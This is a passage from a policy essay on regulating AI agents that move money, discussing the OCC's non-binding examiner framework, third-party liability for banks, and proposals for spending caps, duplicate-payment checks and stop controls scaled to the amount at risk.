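The OCC framework creates no enforceable standards for banks, and most of its suggestions use "may" or "could". According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Still, knowing what examiners may ask gives banks a good reason to prepare answers, and Schroeder (2026) observes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically follow such guidance closely.

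Other changes in 2026 make it harder for examiners to press the point. The OCC (2026) withdrew its 2011 guidance on how banks should test and control their models. The replacement covers neither generative models nor agents, so the main document for these is the non-binding framework. In August the OCC and the FDIC, which insures deposits, also told examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). If a large bank's agent bought the wrong $1,150 ticket for each of 10,000 customers, the $11.5 million total would be a serious loss for the customers but might not be material to the bank.

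The framework is also for banks. It briefly discusses outside agents that enter through a bank's website or app, but it gives the OCC no authority over an independent provider like Ana's. A bank that buys its agent from another company can less easily avoid responsibility. Under guidance that US agencies proposed in September, banks would stay liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

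### Should the category decide?

Legal categories have the advantage of being enforceable. A money transmitter that spends its customers' balances can lose its licence, and the rule is clear before anything goes wrong. Grading by consequence leaves much more to judgment. A company that grades its own agent has a motive to choose a low grade, and its regulator may learn that the grade was too low only after a loss. Rare failures are especially hard to grade because nobody has seen them yet.

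Categories can also hide differences in risk. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, markets and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, from ordinary corporate debt to complex mortgage securities. "Software provider" is similarly broad if it covers both a budgeting app and an agent that can empty a wallet. Sorting all agents into a few risk tiers could cause the same problem, since AAA was itself a risk grade.

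The best argument against relying on the legal category is that it can reward a company for giving up control. For example, a provider might drop its veto over stablecoin payments to avoid needing a state licence. A provider can also escape most of the duties in the first table by moving its agent from its own servers to Ana's laptop. The agent still has access to $10,000, but no company would be able to notice if the agent were paying the same bill every hour.

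Legislators could keep the legal categories and add a short list of duties for any company that sells or runs an agent able to move money without approval. Rules on capital, protected balances and refunds would still apply only to firms that hold money, since other firms have none to protect. The added duties would depend on what the agent can do, and would include checks on duplicates and prices, a spending cap, a stop control and testing after each change of model. Marino and Juels propose something similar for crypto, including tests before release and a way to shut down programs that agents put on a blockchain.

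The main objection is the burden of compliance. A student who publishes a free agent can't monitor the strangers who run it, and a long list of duties would favour large companies. The duties could therefore apply only to those who sell or operate agents, and increase with the amount at risk and how hard it would be to recover. An agent with $5 to spend on data might need only a spending cap and a check for duplicate payments. One that can send $10,000 in stablecoins should also have to pass tests involving dishonest sellers, and wait before making a large payment to someone new.

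Somebody would have to enforce this against companies with no financial licence. Consumer agencies such as the FTC and the CMA already have power over these companies but mostly act after one has misled or harmed its customers. The agencies would probably need a new statute to demand test results in advance. The statute should also state that using the required stop control doesn't by itself make a company a money transmitter.
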